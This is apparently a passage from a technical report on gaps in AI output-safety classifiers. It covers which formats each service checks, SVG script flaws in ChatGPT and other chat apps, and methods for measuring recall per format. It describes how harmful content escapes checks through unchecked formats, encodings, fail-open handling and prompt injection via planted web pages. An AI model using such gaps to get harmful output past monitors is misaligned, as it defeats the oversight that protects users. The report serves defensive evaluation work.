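Model Armor accepts the widest range of documents of the four services. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* (October 2026) lists PDF, CSV, plain text, Word, PowerPoint and Excel files. Model Armor screens the text in these files but not embedded images. If an assistant produces a slide deck with a harmful picture above a bland caption, Model Armor screens only the caption.

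It can also screen separate images in JPEG, PNG or BMP format, up to 4 MB. The standard methods for checking prompts and responses accept only one image at a time, without text. A developer whose assistant returns a paragraph and two pictures would have to split the reply and send each piece separately. Checking the pieces separately could miss a harm that depends on the combination, such as an ordinary photograph of a person with a threat beneath it.

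Google Cloud also says that Model Armor does not cover audio or video, and Model Armor does not decode text in Base64 or other encodings. It accepts Word, PowerPoint and Excel files, including types that can contain macros. Reading the text of such a file does not check what its macros do, and the virus scan described in Google Cloud's *SanitizationResult* reference (September 2026) supports only PDFs.

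Google is clearer than OpenAI about what its classifier did not check. According to Google Cloud (November 2026), Model Armor skips any file or image above 4 MB. When a filter finds nothing in a text, it returns `NO_MATCH_FOUND` if the text is within the limit of 65,536 tokens and `EXECUTION_SKIPPED` if it is longer. An image sent to a location that does not support image screening produces `FAILURE`.

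The overall verdict has only two possible values, match found and no match found. A separate field shows whether all, some or none of the filters ran. If a developer's program doesn't check this field, it may record an unchecked artifact as clean.

The surrounding software may also fail open, letting content through when the check does not work. *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor* (undated), by Promptfoo, a maker of AI testing tools, warns that Google's Vertex platform can skip Model Armor and continue if the service is unavailable. An unblocked reply may therefore not have been checked. Promptfoo recommends logging skipped and failed checks separately from clean ones.

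### Open-weight classifiers

Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are open-weight classifiers, which anyone can download and run. Llama Guard 3, the version used in the experiments described earlier, is a text model. Llama Guard 4, which Meta released in April 2025, accepts both text and images. Google's first ShieldGemma, from 2024, classifies text, while ShieldGemma 2, from March 2025, checks images for sexual content, violence and dangerous content.

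The developer's own software opens each file and passes the classifier a grid of pixels, so that software determines which file types the classifier can check. Pillow, a Python library for images, opens an animated GIF at its first frame. A developer who doesn't know this could accidentally check only that frame, as Azure does, and the gap would be undocumented. The developer also decides what happens when a file won't open. If the program catches the error and moves on to the next file, it fails open, letting the unopened file through unchecked.

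### The coverage so far

The providers define their categories differently, so the rows below match only roughly. A dash means the provider lists no separate category, though another of its categories may cover some of the same content.

| Harm | omni-moderation (Nov 2026) | Bedrock, Standard tier (Jul–Nov 2026) | Azure (about 2024) | Model Armor (Oct 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | Text | Text, code, images | Text, images | Text, documents |
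| Harassment or insults | Text | Text, code, images | – | Text, documents |
| Sexual content | Text, images | Text, code, images | Text, images | Text, documents |
| Sexual content involving minors | Text | – | – | Text, documents |
| Violence | Text, images | Text, code, images | Text, images | Unclear |
| Self-harm | Text, images | – | Text, images | – |
| Crime or dangerous activity | Text | Text, code, images in four Regions | – | Text, documents |

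Model Armor's entry for violence is unclear because Google's technical reference lists that category but its overview does not. The Model Armor column also leaves out images because the overview describes image screening as a search for "policy violations" in general.

The limits on image files are easier to compare:

| Classifier | Accepted types | Size limit | What it leaves out | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
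| omni-moderation | Not listed; the examples are PNG and JPEG | 20 MB | Seven of the 13 categories | Nov 2026 |
| Bedrock | PNG, JPEG | 4 MB | Text after the first 100 words | Jul 2026 |
| Azure | JPEG, PNG, GIF, BMP, TIFF, WebP | 4 MB | Frames after the first | May 2026 |
| Model Armor | JPEG, PNG, BMP | 4 MB | Images inside documents | Oct 2026 |

A company can fill some of these gaps by using two classifiers. For example, Bedrock and Azure both check pictures for hate, which omni-moderation does not. No combination of the four covers audio or video, so a company whose assistant speaks would have to check a transcript or find a classifier made for sound.

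None of the published lists of image types includes SVG. Oracle's *Add Image Moderation to OCI Generative AI Guardrails* (undated) describes a similar service that accepts JPEG, PNG and WebP files, but not SVG. A developer can send an SVG file's source as text or convert the file to PNG first, with the drawbacks already described for the green-circle file.

Entries like these go out of date quickly. Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* record a limit of 2,000 tokens for every filter in May 2025 and 65,536 for most filters by August 2026. Model Armor added image screening in June 2026, as a preview.

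### Accepting a format and detecting harm in it

The entries in these tables show which formats a provider checks, not how much harmful content the checks detect. "Images" in the row for hate means that the provider checks images for hate, but that check might catch nine hateful images in ten or only two. A wrong "clean" verdict from a weak check is also harder to notice than a missing verdict, because every field in the response will show that the check ran normally.

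Providers sometimes publish effectiveness figures. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces the general availability of industry-leading image content filters* (2025) advertised safeguards that could block "up to 88%" of harmful multimodal content. This is a best-case figure, and because it combines text and images, it does not show how well the filters work on images alone. AWS published it in March 2025, eight months before extending the filters to code.

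Even a precise figure may not hold for a different set of images. The recall of OpenAI's image check fell when Images 2.0 used reasoning before generating an image, but the documentation for such a check would have listed "images" in both cases.

Microsoft (undated) acknowledges a similar problem with languages. It trained and tested its text classifiers in eight languages, including English, Chinese and Portuguese. The classifiers also accept many other languages, but Microsoft warns that accuracy may vary and tells customers to run their own tests. The same advice makes sense for formats, especially code, because a classifier may have been trained mostly on prose.

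## Image files that contain scripts

The green-circle file was harmless, but an SVG can be picture, text and program at once, so it can also do damage. Long before chatbots, *Crouching Tiger* (2011) studied SVG images as tools for attacking browsers such as Firefox 4, Internet Explorer 9 and Opera 11. AI products add a new route for such attacks, because a language model can write an SVG on request and the app may display it immediately.

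### What an SVG can do besides draw

Active content means the parts of a file that a renderer executes or fetches. Grida's *Untrusted SVG rendering*, a survey from a maker of design software, finds several kinds in SVG:

- Scripts are programs in JavaScript, the usual language of web pages.
- Event handlers are bits of code attached to a shape. Some run when the user clicks, and others run without the user doing anything.
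- Links usually lead to another web page, but the address in a link can also contain code.
- Embedded HTML puts part of a web page, such as a form, inside the picture.
- External references make the browser fetch something from another computer, such as a font or a photograph. The fetch alone tells that computer's owner that someone has opened the file.

Animation is a borderline case. A browser can move or recolour shapes on a schedule without running any script, but an animation can also change where a link leads.

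### Where the code runs

Whether any of this works depends on how the browser loads the file. W3C's *Conformance Criteria*, a chapter of the SVG standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, defines five processing modes. They differ in whether they allow scripts, external references, animation and user interaction. The way a web page includes the file determines the mode:

| How the browser gets the file | Scripts | External references | Animation | Clicks and links |
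|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its code is part of an ordinary web page ("inline") | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The user opens it directly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The page loads it in a fully sandboxed frame | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The page loads it as an image, with an `img` tag | No | No | Yes | No |

The last row exists because websites have long let strangers supply pictures, such as profile photos, and a photo can't run code. HTML therefore requires images to be unscripted and non-interactive. The SVG Working Group's *SVG Integration* applies this rule by requiring browsers to disable scripting in any SVG that an `img` tag loads.

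If a page loads the green-circle file as an image, a tap does nothing, but if a developer pastes the file's code into the page, the script runs as part of that page. The script selects the first circle in the document, so if another drawing with a circle comes earlier on the page, a tap on that circle will turn it red. A hostile script pasted in the same way could read whatever else is on the page, which in a chat app might include the user's conversations.

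Willison (2024) showed in *Mastodon discussion about sandboxing SVG data* that a script inside an SVG did not run while the image was in an `img` tag, but ran once the user opened the same image in a new tab.

The same file may be safe in one part of an app and dangerous in another. An output classifier that checks only the file can't detect this difference, so the company also has to know where its app will put the file.

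### A forbidden drawing or a harmful script

An SVG can cause harm through what it draws or through what it runs, and these need different checks.

Suppose the book-club assistant writes a script-free SVG of the gardener tipping poison into the soup. The harm is all in the drawing, so someone has to render the file before a picture classifier can catch it. The published lists of image types described earlier leave out SVG, as does *FAQ / Image Moderation* from Sightengine, another company that sells picture moderation.

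Suppose the assistant writes an image file that draws a bookshelf but also contains a script that sends the reader's chat history to a stranger. A classifier that checks the rendered image would miss the script, because the image shows only the bookshelf.

Nearly all the public evidence from AI products concerns scripts and other active content. Security researchers have looked for flaws that let such content run in web software for decades and have established ways of reporting them, but there is no equivalent catalogue of drawings that got past a classifier.

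### The ChatGPT vulnerability

MITRE's *CVE-2025-43714* (2025), an entry in the main public catalogue of software flaws, describes a problem that affected ChatGPT up to 30 March 2025. ChatGPT rendered SVG inline instead of showing the code as text. This allowed HTML injection, in which an outsider's markup becomes part of the page. The outsider could then display a false message or a deceptive link that seemed to come from ChatGPT.

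According to Cyber Security News' *ChatGPT Vulnerability Malicious images*, the drawing appeared when someone reopened a chat or opened a public link to it, so anyone who followed a shared link was also at risk. OpenAI reportedly disabled link sharing in response but had not yet released a full fix when the article appeared.

The article seems to overstate the flaw by calling it critical and saying that it let scripts run. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-43714* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates its severity as medium, at 6.5 out of 10. GCVE's *CVE-2025-43714* (2025) includes an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which knew of no exploitation in May 2025 and rated the technical impact as partial. MITRE's description mentions HTML injection but not scripts, and the article's explanation of how a script would run comes from a report about a different platform.

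The flaw could still have hurt people in ways a script scanner would not catch. A researcher quoted in the article argued that deceptive pictures are abuse even without JavaScript, and the article warns that flashing images could affect people with photosensitive epilepsy.

### Similar flaws in other chat apps

Several open-source chat apps have had related problems, and in these cases scripts clearly could run.

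| App | Artifact | Flaw published | Fixed in version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobe Chat | SVG | September 2025 | 1.129.4 |
| Lobe Chat | Mermaid diagram | 2026 | 2.0.0-next.180 |
| DeepChat | SVG | May 2026 | 1.0.4-beta.1 |
| Open WebUI | SVG | May 2026 | 0.6.31 |
| LibreChat | Markdown document | June 2026 | 0.8.4-rc1 |

Lobe Chat inserted SVG artifacts from the model's replies directly into its page. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-59417* (2025), anyone who could get content into a conversation could exploit this. For example, an attacker could put instructions for the model on a web page that the assistant would read, or take over a tool connected to the assistant. This could happen even if the user's request was innocent. SentinelOne's *CVE-2025-59417* adds that an attacker could then run programs on the user's computer.

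Lobe Chat's developers fixed the SVG flaw, but the app had the same weakness in how it handled Mermaid, a language for describing diagrams in text. OSV's *GHSA-4gpc-rhpj-9443* explains that Lobe Chat passed Mermaid code from users or the model straight to the program that draws the diagrams. Vulners' *CVE-2026-23733* confirms that this flaw could also let an attacker run programs on the victim's machine.

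DeepChat searched the raw text of each SVG for dangerous links, but the browser decoded that text before using it, so an encoded link could pass the check. OSV's *CVE-2026-43900* (2026) rates this parser differential 9.3 out of 10 for severity, although the attack worked only if the victim interacted with the drawing.

OSV's *CVE-2026-45346* (2026) describes a flaw in Open WebUI's SVG renderer. Corgea's *Open WebUI Has Stored Cross-Site Scripting in SVG Renderer* explains that an attacker could save code permanently in the app, where it would outlast the conversation that created it, and use it to steal data. OSV's *CVE-2026-54025* (2026) describes a flaw in LibreChat's preview of Markdown, a simple way of formatting text that chatbots routinely use.

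The developers' mistake was to give a stranger's markup the same access as their own page, though better output classifiers might have caught some hostile artifacts in these apps.

### A phishing file probably written by a language model

Microsoft's *AI vs AI* (2025) describes an August 2025 email campaign, sent from a small business's hacked account, that mainly targeted US organisations. The attachment was an SVG file named to look like a PDF. When someone opened it, a script sent their browser to a web page with a CAPTCHA. Microsoft blocked the campaign and saw nothing beyond that page, but thinks a fake sign-in page to collect passwords would very likely have followed.

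The file's script was hidden among words and chart elements that made the file look like a business dashboard. Microsoft suspected that a language model had helped to write the file, and used its own AI assistant, Security Copilot, to check. Security Copilot rated this as highly likely, based on signs that included long descriptive names with random endings, an over-engineered structure and wordy, generic comments.

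That is reasonable evidence but not proof. A person using a code-hiding tool might produce some of the same signs, and Microsoft had no confession or chat log to compare with the verdict. Microsoft also didn't name a model, so we can't tell whether an output classifier missed the file or whether the model had one at all.

Microsoft's filters caught the emails mostly from evidence outside the drawing. The sender and recipient addresses matched, the real targets were hidden, and the script led to a domain with a history of phishing. An AI company checking the file as its model writes it wouldn't have the email, but it would have the request that produced the file.

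One of the signals Microsoft's filters treated as suspicious was disguised code, whatever the code did. This signal would carry over well to output classifiers. A chart or a birthday card rarely needs disguised code, so a classifier could reasonably withhold an SVG that contains it.

### Forbidden drawings remain untested

There appears to be no published test of how often language models draw forbidden pictures as SVG, or how often classifiers catch them. Researchers have mostly measured quality. *Leveraging Large Language Models For Scalable Vector Graphics Processing* (2025), a review of the field, describes evaluation with scores such as FID, which statistically compares generated pictures with real ones, and CLIP Score, which measures how well a picture matches its description. A model that faithfully drew a forbidden request would get a high CLIP Score.

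Some developers don't think the risk is large enough to need special safeguards. *VFIG* (2026), which presents models that turn existing figures into SVG, argues in its safeguards statement that these models do not produce natural images, faces or other content with a raised risk of misuse. That argument is reasonable for a tool that redraws scientific diagrams, because the user already has the picture, but it is weaker for a general chatbot that draws whatever people describe.

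A picture can be harmful without being realistic. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 image generators on 669 requests for pictures that would help someone do harm, for example by guiding a dangerous action or supporting a deception. The generators rarely refused, and the safety detectors in the study had limited coverage of such pictures. The study did not test language models writing SVG. But SVG is best suited to pictures such as diagrams, labels and official-looking forms, so the result is at least a reason to run that test.

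Even if an SVG file is rendered before it is checked, a picture classifier might miss the drawing or put it in the wrong category. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) tested moderation services from OpenAI and Amazon on pictures that several generators had made from harmful prompts. For one generator, SD3.5, OpenAI's classifier flagged 73.2% of the pictures from self-harm prompts as violent but fewer than 6% as self-harm. A company that acted only on the self-harm score would have let nearly all of them through. These were ordinary pixel images, so SVG would add further difficulties.

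### Defences and what they cost

For scripts, developers have well-understood defences. Most of them do nothing about a forbidden drawing.

| Defence | Does a script still run? | Can the file still fetch things? | Forbidden drawing | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitising with an allowlist | Only if the sanitiser misses it | Depends on the list | Still there | Embedded HTML, often animation |
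| Loading as an image | No | No | Still there | Links, clicks, selectable text |
| Isolated frame, scripts off | No | Yes | Still there | Scripted features |
| Strict content security policy | No | Depends on the policy | Still there | Scripted features |
| Conversion to pixels | No | Not if the converter forbids it | A picture classifier can check it | Sharp enlargement, editing, interaction |

An allowlist names what a file may contain, and anything else must be removed. This is safer than listing dangerous parts, because leaving out an item by mistake removes a feature instead of creating a security hole. Salesforce's *SVG Allowlist for Lightning Web Security* permits 44 elements, including circles, paths and text, but not scripts. With this allowlist, the green circle would keep its shape and caption but stop responding to taps.

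A list of permitted elements isn't enough, since a permitted circle can have an event handler and a permitted link can have code in its address. Grida describes how the drawing app tldraw also restricts what each element may point to. For example, links may lead only to web and email addresses, and pictures inside the drawing must be pixel images stored in the file. Developers also disagree about which elements to permit. Salesforce permits an element called `use`, which copies one part of a drawing to another place, while the popular sanitiser DOMPurify removes it by default. DOMPurify also removes embedded HTML, which has repeatedly caused problems for Mermaid and the dashboard software Grafana because both need it.

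A sanitiser applies the list by parsing the file, deleting whatever isn't allowed and writing a new version, which the browser then parses. If the browser interprets the new file differently from the sanitiser, deleted behaviour can come back. Grida cites flaws of this kind in DOMPurify from 2020 and 2024, both since fixed.

Other sanitisers have missed unsafe content. According to OSV's *GHSA-2p49-hgcm-8545* (2026), an optional script remover in SVGO, a tool for tidying SVG files, left some working scripts in place. GitLab's *GHSA-93vf-569f-22cq* (2026) describes a PHP sanitiser that didn't inspect style rules, so a sanitised file could still make the browser contact an attacker's computer.

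The broadest test so far is PortSwigger's *Scalable Vector Grief* (2026), in which Gareth Heyes, a researcher at that web security company, tried to get past eight popular SVG sanitisers and succeeded with six. Heyes chose the eight by asking ChatGPT which were most popular, so they aren't a careful sample. The result also doesn't mean that six in eight hostile files get through, since most attackers are less skilled than a specialist and many hostile scripts are crude. But an attacker needs only one method that works, and can reuse it until the developers release a fix and every app installs it. A company that relies on sanitising alone is therefore assuming that its sanitiser has no undiscovered hole, which is unlikely on this evidence.

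**Loading the file as an image** takes little work and is much more dependable, because the browser doesn't run any script in an image, so it doesn't need to recognise the dangerous ones. This method suits charts and illustrations that people only look at. The rest of the page can't access the picture's contents, so an editor like tldraw can't use this method for a drawing the user is working on. Fonts and photographs stored outside the file also fail to load, and the drawing may look wrong without any error message.

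Grida says that animation stops as well, but the W3C standard allows it in an `img` tag, so a picture could still flash. The protection also ends when the user opens or downloads the file, as it did when Willison opened one in a new tab. The company can reduce that risk by keeping such files on a separate domain, away from the user's account.

A sandboxed frame displays the image file as a separate document inside the page. With every restriction on, scripts don't run, but animation and ordinary links still work. The file can also load external resources unless another rule prevents it.

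Some artifacts are useless without their scripts, so a company may decide to let the scripts run in the frame. Grida advises against ever doing this for untrusted content. A company that does it anyway must not also let the frame count as part of its own website, because a script with both permissions can remove the frame's sandbox.

A **content security policy** is a set of rules that a website sends with a page and the browser enforces. A strict policy blocks scripts, event handlers and code in links even if the sanitiser missed them, so it is a good second layer of protection. It doesn't stop animation, and rules about scripts don't stop external pictures from loading. Developers can easily weaken the policy by accident. If they allow inline scripts on the whole page because an unrelated part needs them, they also remove the protection against scripts in SVG.

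The company can convert the SVG to pixels on its own server and deliver a PNG. That removes all the active content and lets a picture classifier examine exactly what the user will see. The company has to deliver the PNG rather than just check it, because the original SVG still contains the script. The user loses animation, links, editing and sharp enlargement, and a screen reader can't read the caption unless the company supplies it separately.

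The converter is itself a renderer and needs the same care. W3C's "secure static" mode is the right setting for it because it turns off scripts, external references, animation and interaction. Otherwise, a file that can fetch things might make the company's server contact addresses chosen by a stranger. Transparency can also cause trouble. Sightengine notes that most of its models discard transparency in PNG files to find faint or hidden content. But a black line drawing on a transparent background may then become a solid black rectangle, which any classifier would pass. Filling the transparent areas with the page's background colour before the check avoids this.

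### HTML, Markdown and PDF

Most of these defences also work for HTML, though loading the file as an image does not. Sanitising is less attractive because it removes scripts, which a web page written by a model often needs, so an isolated frame with a strict policy is usually better.

Markdown needs attention even though it looks like plain text. The security company Permiso found that when ChatGPT summarised a web page, its reply could include live links from the page and automatically load the page's images. Loading the images gave their owner the user's IP address and the time of the reply. An app can prevent this leak by refusing to load images from unknown addresses.

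A PDF can also contain scripts and links, but whether they work depends on the program that opens it, and the web page's security policy doesn't apply to a downloaded copy. Sanitising a file and converting it to pixels are the defences that still work after a download, because they change the file itself. Converting a PDF to page images removes searchable text and working forms, so a company might use page images for a preview and offer a sanitised PDF to download.

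## Measuring the gap between formats

To find out whether its classifier catches a forbidden drawing in an SVG file, a company has to test it. The company can put the same content into each format that its assistant delivers and compare the classifier's results. If the classifier flags one version in a matched pair (the same content in two formats) and passes the other, the format is the most likely reason.

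### How to run the test

The book-club publisher could do it like this:

1. Collect spoilers and harmless sentences on similar subjects. "The gardener poisoned the soup" might go with "The gardener watered the roses".
2. Express every sentence in every format the assistant can deliver, such as chat text, a PNG picture, a web page, an SVG drawing and a recording.
3. Check that the meaning survived. People who haven't seen the original sentence open the finished file and say what it tells them. If they can't tell who poisoned the soup, the publisher repairs that version or leaves it out.
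4. Send each version to the classifier by the route that real artifacts take, and record whether the classifier flagged it, passed it or didn't check it.
5. Compare the verdicts item by item.

The publisher can then work out three numbers for each format f:

- Recall, R_f, is the share of spoilers that the classifier flags in that format.
- The coverage gap is R_ref − R_f, where "ref" is a reference format, usually plain text.
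- Discrimination, D_f, is the share of spoilers flagged minus the share of harmless items flagged.

Here are some invented results for 100 spoilers and 100 harmless sentences:

| Format | Spoilers flagged | Harmless items flagged | Gap (points) | D_f (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat text | 90 | 5 | 0 | 85 |
| PNG | 80 | 10 | 10 | 70 |
| Web page | 90 | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| SVG | 0 | 0 | 90 | 0 |
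| Recording | 100 | 100 | −10 | 0 |

The web page results show why the test needs harmless items. Recall on web pages matches recall on chat text, but only because the classifier flags most web pages, whatever they contain. Recordings have the highest recall in the table, but the classifier may not be analyzing them at all, since a company that fails closed on audio, withholding every recording, would get the same results.

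SVG and recordings are both blind cells, since the classifier's verdict never changes. A D_f of zero isn't enough to show this, because a classifier that flagged a third of all artifacts at random would also score about zero, even though its verdicts would vary.

Small gaps may be due to chance. Suppose the classifier flags 12 of 100 spoilers only as text and 4 only as PNG, and gives the other 84 the same verdict in both formats. The gap is 8 points. If format made no difference, each of the 16 disagreements would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as lopsided as 12 to 4 would happen about 8% of the time. This is the exact McNemar test, which works only when each spoiler is tested in both formats. The publisher would need more spoilers before drawing a conclusion.

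### Metamorphic testing

The idea comes from metamorphic testing, a way of testing software without a list of right answers. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, then looks for cases where it doesn't. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) applied this to text moderation in *MTTM*. They altered toxic messages in eleven ways they had seen real users try, and expected the verdict to stay the same. Depending on the kind of message and alteration, up to 83.9% of the altered messages got past Google's software, 82.5% past Huawei's and 51% past Baidu's.

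In *An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words*, much of the same team (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) then turned toxic messages into images in 21 ways and sent them to moderation services from Google, Microsoft, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. The share each service missed ranged from 2% or less to 100%, depending on how the researchers had altered the image.

These tests found weaknesses, but they don't measure a format gap very well. Every picture had some visual alteration, so a miss could come from the alteration or from the conversion to a picture. The researchers also kept only messages that the software had flagged in their original form. That sets recall on the originals at 100% and leaves out any message that the software would have caught only as a picture. Since all the messages were toxic, software that flagged everything would have received a perfect score.

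The researchers also used the results to improve an open moderation system. After they retrained it on 1,000 of the images it had missed, its error rates fell from 44–100% to 4–36%. They tested it on the same kinds of alteration it had trained on, so it might do worse on new ones.

### The same requests as text and as pictures

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, ran a cleaner test, though on users' requests rather than replies. They sent each guard 100 harmful requests as text, then sent the same words as a plain, legible picture with a fixed harmless sentence in the text field, and changed nothing else.

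WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 accept only text, while GuardReasoner-VL also accepts images. The researchers also tried two sets of 100 harmless requests, one of ordinary questions and one of "hard" questions chosen because they resemble harmful ones.

| Guard | Form | Harmful blocked | Hard harmless blocked | Ordinary harmless blocked | D_f, hard | D_f, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | Text | 100 | 78 | 13 | 22 | 87 |
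| WildGuard | Image | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Text | 81 | 10 | 1 | 71 | 80 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Image | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | Text | 99 | 76 | 14 | 23 | 85 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | Image | 99 | 81 | 11 | 18 | 88 |

Both text guards passed all 300 pictures, harmful and harmless, so their verdict was the same whatever the picture contained. Without the harmless pictures, this result could have been mistaken for poor accuracy. The guards have no image input, and the test software dropped each picture before calling them. An engineer could have predicted the result from the guards' documentation. The test is more useful for a commercial classifier, where a customer can't see what happens to the file. But if that classifier flagged nothing, the customer still couldn't tell whether it had received the pictures.

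GuardReasoner-VL closed the gap between formats, but it also blocked 11 of 100 ordinary harmless pictures and 81 of the 100 hard ones, all of which a text guard would have let through. It overblocked text about as much, so the problem isn't specific to pictures.

The choice of harmless items also changes how the guards compare. WildGuard is slightly better than Llama Guard 3 at telling harmful text from ordinary questions, but far worse at telling it from hard ones. A company should probably test both kinds of questions and report the results separately. People don't typically ask the hard questions, so the 78% figure for them doesn't estimate how often WildGuard would annoy a normal user.

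The zeros should carry over to output classifiers, because a model with no image input can't read a picture no matter who made it. A company could change that by extracting the words from each picture first. The other figures are less likely to carry over, since guards often perform differently on replies than on requests.

### Separating the guard's refusals from the model's

A user who gets a refusal can't easily tell whether the guard blocked the request or passed it to the model, which then declined to answer. Published safety scores usually add the two kinds of refusal together.

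Zhang and colleagues separated blocks by the guard from refusals by the model. When a guard blocks a request, the software returns a fixed refusal message and never calls the model, so they counted exact copies of that message as blocks. They then used a language model to judge which of the remaining replies were refusals. No reply can fall into both groups, and the same method works on replies saved from old experiments.

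With an open model called InternVL3-8B and the harmful requests in pictures, the combined score made the guards look similar:

| Guard | Total refusals | By the guard | By the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-VL | 100 | 99 | 1 |
| WildGuard | 91 | 0 | 91 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 91 | 0 | 91 |

The text guards contributed nothing, and InternVL3 refused most of the requests on its own. A company looking only at the first column might miss this and conclude that a text guard handles pictures nearly as well as a multimodal one.

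That would be a serious mistake if the company later changed its model. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with Pixtral-12B, an open model that refuses much less. The next table shows how many of the 100 requests led to a harmful reply:

| Model | Form | No guard | WildGuard | Llama Guard 3 | GuardReasoner-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | Text | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| InternVL3-8B | Image | 8 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
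| Pixtral-12B | Text | 45 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Pixtral-12B | Image | 60 | 59 | 61 | 2 |

If a company using WildGuard replaced InternVL3 with Pixtral and left the guard unchanged, harmful replies to the picture requests would rise from 7 to 59. If it tested only text, it would see no harmful replies before or after the change.

Format can also affect how often the model refuses harmless requests. With no defence in place, Gemini 2.0 Flash refused 20 of 100 harmless questions sent as text, and 79 when the researchers attached an unrelated picture to the same questions. Attributing every refusal to the guard would therefore greatly overstate the guard's false positive rate.

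The equivalent step for outputs is to record whether the generator produced the forbidden artifact. If an assistant declines to draw the gardener poisoning the soup, the output classifier has nothing to catch, so recall should be calculated only on the drawings the assistant produced.

### Giving the classifier the wrong version

The three percentages in the paper's title are the guard's share of all refusals, calculated as the guard's blocks divided by the sum of its blocks and the model's refusals. WildGuard's share was 0% when the request was in a picture. When the researchers disguised the requests as text with two kinds of encoding, WildGuard blocked 28 to 30 of 100 and the model refused another 34 to 44, so WildGuard's share was 41% to 45%.

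The 99% came from a change in the test. The researchers still sent the disguised requests to the model but gave the guard the originals in plain English. The guard then blocked 98 of them. In actual use, no guard would have the plain version, because an attacker wouldn't supply it.

The same change had a large effect on ECSO, a defence that rechecks the model's answer when a request comes with a picture. In one set of tests, ECSO seemed to cut harmful replies by 63 percentage points when it had the plain request. When it had only the disguised request, the reduction was 3 points, which could have been chance.

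This mistake is easy to make. Zhang and colleagues examined the code of four other test programs and a widely used benchmark, a standard set of test items. The benchmark stores the plain and disguised versions of each request side by side, without marking which one the attacker sends. The researchers found no published result that the mistake had distorted.

An output test could go wrong in the same way. The publisher's test program would probably store each spoiler sentence next to the SVG file made from it. If a programmer accidentally passes the classifier the sentence instead of the file, the SVG row will match the text row and the gap will seem to be zero. Logging what the classifier received would reveal the error.

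Some output classifiers, such as Anthropic's newer system, receive the user's request in normal use. A test of such a classifier can fairly include the request, provided it is given as the user wrote it.

### Why an average can hide a blind cell

Suppose a company's harmful artifacts divide among formats in the same proportions as its traffic:

| Format | Share of traffic | Recall | Contribution |
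|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 96% | 0.95 | 0.912 |
| Raster images, such as PNG | 3% | 0.90 | 0.027 |
| SVG | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| All | 100% | | 0.939 |

The overall recall of 0.939 is the share of harmful artifacts the classifier catches if people keep using the product as they do now. But someone who wants a forbidden drawing and can ask for any format can choose one where recall is 0. To describe that person's chances of evading the classifier, the company should report the lowest recall among the formats available for that kind of harm.

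The average is also a poor basis for choosing which classifier to improve. Raising SVG recall from 0 to 0.80 would add only 0.008 to overall recall, while raising text recall from 0.95 to 0.96 would add 0.0096. A team with a target for overall recall would therefore make more progress by slightly improving the text classifier than by fixing the SVG gap.

Random sampling makes the gap hard to find. In a random sample of 1,000 harmful artifacts from this company, only about ten would be SVG files. If the classifier missed all ten, its true SVG recall could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. It is better to test a fixed number of harmful artifacts in each format, however rare.

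A result of 0 flagged out of 100 is compatible with a true recall of up to about 3%, because at that rate the chance of seeing no flags would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or just under 5%. This doesn't matter for the text guards in the previous experiment, which by design can't read a picture. The difference between 0% and 3% is small for users, but it matters to the engineer, who needs to know whether the file is reaching the classifier.

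### Audio, video and blank files

*Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of material. It combined 183,977 items from 37 existing collections, covering text, images, audio, video and mixtures of these, and used these items to compare general AI models and dedicated guards, most of which accept all four modalities. Like Zhang's experiment, it tested them on user requests, not outputs.

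In one part of the benchmark, the average recall of the main group of models was:

| What the request contained | Average recall |
|---|---|
| Text | 86% |
| Images | 89% |
| Audio | 90% |
| Video | 42% |
| Text and images | 83% |
| Text and audio | 87% |
| Text and video | 76% |
| Text, video and audio | 93% |

The 42% average for video probably overstates how well the models detect harmful clips. Only two of the 13 models that accepted video caught more than 65% of them: Qwen2.5-Omni-3B (100%) and MultiGuard (98%). In another part of the benchmark, the researchers replaced harmful content with blanks, such as a white picture, a silent recording or an empty video. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B flagged half of the blank videos and nearly everything else, and MultiGuard flagged 55% of the blank videos, so evidently neither model caught harmful videos mainly by understanding them. Without these two models,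 average recall on video would be 31%.

Average recall on video was higher, at 86%, on Video-SafetyBench, a separate collection that pairs clips with written questions. Recall on video may therefore depend more on the choice of clips than on the format. The words in a written question or a soundtrack may also make the guard's task easier, though the benchmark doesn't test this directly.

The researchers also paired harmless pictures, recordings and clips with innocent instructions whose wording often appears in jailbreaks. On average, the models wrongly flagged 46% of the picture requests, 29% of the audio requests and 39% of the video requests. They wrongly flagged only 10% to 17% of ordinary harmless requests. The hard and ordinary questions earlier showed the same pattern, so a single false positive rate is not very informative unless the tester also describes the harmless items.

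Blank files are easy to add to an output test. The publisher could send an empty SVG, a white PNG and a silent recording before making any spoilers. If the classifier flags them, its recall in that format isn't reliable evidence that it can detect spoilers. If it doesn't flag them, the publisher learns much less, since a classifier that ignores the format altogether wouldn't flag them either.

### A test of generated pictures

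FVH-Bench comes closer to testing an output classifier's task, because its test items are pictures that AI systems made. Zhu and colleagues ran several safety detectors on 700 pictures. Human reviewers had confirmed 500 of them as harmful, including diagrams, forms and fake screens that could help someone do harm. The other 200 were harmless pictures of the same general kinds.

| Detector | What it received | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged | D_f (points) |
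|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard 1.2 | Picture | 1.6% | 0% | 1.6 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | Picture | 5.6% | 5.5% | 0.1 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Picture | 14.6% | 0% | 14.6 |
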